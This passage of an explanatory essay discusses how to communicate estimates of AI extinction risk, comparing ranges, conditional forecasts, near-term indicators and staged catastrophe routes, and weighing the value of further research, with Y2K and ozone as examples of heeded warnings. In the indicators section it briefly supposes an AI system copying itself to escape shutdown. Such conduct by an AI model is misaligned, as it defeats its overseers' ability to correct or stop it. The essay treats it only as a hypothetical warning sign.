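In his dispute with Schneider, Simon offered to bet environmentalists that any trend in human welfare would improve. Schneider and Paul Ehrlich named 15 environmental trends they would bet on getting worse. Simon refused, saying he didn't offer bets on physical conditions such as the state of the ozone layer. Making the claims precise enough to bet on showed that the two sides had been talking about different things, which readers could easily have missed while Simon was saying that the pessimists had been "proven entirely wrong".

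### Alternatives to a single figure

A range shows how unsure the speaker is, but a listener who has to make a decision still needs to turn it into one number. The arithmetic midpoint of "1% to 30%" is 15.5%, and the geometric midpoint is about 5.5%. If the threshold for acting is 10%, the choice of midpoint determines whether the listener acts. The speaker can help by giving an average along with the range, and by saying whether the range covers every value they think possible or only the most plausible ones.

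A *conditional forecast* gives the risk if people do some particular thing. Here are two imaginary forecasters considering a treaty on AI:

| | Risk without the treaty | Risk with the treaty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 49% | 1 percentage point |
| Ben | 5% | 2% | 3 percentage points |

Anna's P(doom) is 50% and Ben's is 5%, but Ben has three times as much reason to support the treaty. A headline that gave only those two figures would suggest that Anna has more reason to support it.

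Conditional forecasts have their own problems. The world will either sign the treaty or not, so one of each person's two forecasts can never be tested. A frightening accident might also make the treaty more likely, so the risk in worlds with a treaty could be high even though the treaty itself reduced it. Forecasters have to say whether they are estimating the treaty's effect or only the risk in worlds where it is signed. People may also drop the condition when they repeat the number. One commenter on the forum post worried that this would happen to estimates that assume somebody builds superintelligence with today's methods. Its builders will probably use different methods, so repeating such an estimate without the condition could greatly overstate the actual risk.

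Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction. This makes them explain how they think the danger works instead of just giving a number. But commenters found the question unclear because it doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, or whether "prevent" means cutting the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. Comparing two people's answers would still require probabilities.

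*Near-term indicators* are smaller events that people can observe. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard includes forecasts of AI causing a thousand deaths or a billion dollars or so in losses, and Harford thinks we might learn something about larger risks from such events. People can at least score these forecasts against what happens. How much the events reveal about extinction depends on whether small and large disasters have the same causes. We would learn little about whether people can control a superintelligence from a run of chatbot-assisted frauds, and more from an AI system that copied itself to escape shutdown. Small accidents can also make a large one less likely if they frighten people into fixing the problem.

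Researchers can also describe a route to catastrophe without estimating its probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides one kind of route into stages: an AI-related failure has serious effects, these spread, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and people can't recover. Each stage needs its own evidence, so proving that AI can cause great harm doesn't prove that it can cause extinction. The list also shows where protection could help, since blocking any essential stage closes that route. It doesn't show how much to spend on protection, because that depends on how likely each stage is and how many other routes remain open.

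These formats work best together. A finance ministry could use a range for the total risk, conditional forecasts for each policy and a few indicators that would change its mind. A television interview may have time for only one. An estimate of how much a specific policy would reduce the risk would often be more useful there than P(doom), though a speaker who has no such estimate shouldn't invent one.

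### Time spent on the estimate

Research on an estimate takes people and money that could have gone to prevention. The 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project spent about 1,200 hours on it in total, judging by the median for each side, and the two sides' median estimates still ended up more than a hundredfold apart. The project identified what they disagreed about, which may be more useful than the small changes in their estimates.

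More research has value only if it could change a decision, and waiting for it can use up the time left to act. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a danger is real. A precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $3 billion of harm if the danger is real. Acting now gives an expected gain of

$$0.6 \times 3 - 1 = 0.8,$$

or $800 million. A year's study would settle the question, so the government would pay for the precaution only if it was needed. If the delay reduced the harm prevented by a tenth, to $2.7 billion, waiting would be worth

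$$0.6 \times (2.7 - 1) = 1.02,$$

or about $1 billion, minus the cost of the study. If the delay cut the harm prevented by half, waiting would be worth only $300 million, and the government should act first. The two options break even when the delay costs about 22% of the benefit, assuming that the study is free.

Improving an estimate conflicts less with reducing the risk when the same work does both. Testing an AI system for dangerous abilities improves the estimate and may also stop a company from releasing the system. By contrast, another survey asking the same experts for their P(doom) is unlikely to reduce the risk or change anyone's plans.

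### Warnings that people heed

A successful warning can look like a mistake. Jonas wrote that people prophesy doom to prevent it, so it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists later because things turned out well. "To have been wrong may be their merit," he concluded. The Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith*, a review of his book, compares him to his biblical namesake Jonah, whose warnings led a city to repent and saved it from destruction.

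Before 2000, engineers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and might mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Many people decided that the experts had exaggerated. The repairs fixed real faults, but countries that prepared much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures, so the warnings may have been useful but too strong.

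The ozone layer is a clearer success. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases, and the layer is slowly recovering. Researchers measured the damage before governments acted and observed the results afterwards, so it is hard to argue that the danger was imaginary.

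How much a safe outcome should count against a forecaster depends on what people did in the meantime. Suppose a listener finds two forecasters equally credible. One says that a disaster has a 30% chance of happening if nobody acts, and the other says 1%. If nobody acts and no disaster happens, the listener's credence in the first forecaster should fall from 50% to

$$\frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.99} \approx 41\%.$$

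If people remove nine-tenths of the risk, the two forecasts become 3% and 0.1%. A safe outcome should then lower the listener's credence only to

$$\frac{0.97}{0.97 + 0.999} \approx 49\%.$$

Anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can claim that the warning worked. The claim is much more believable if the forecaster said in advance how likely the disaster was with and without action, and what people would have to do to prevent it. Ord does part of this by estimating the risk at one in three under business as usual and one in six once people's efforts are allowed for. If humanity gets through the century safely, historians will at least be able to check whether people made those efforts.
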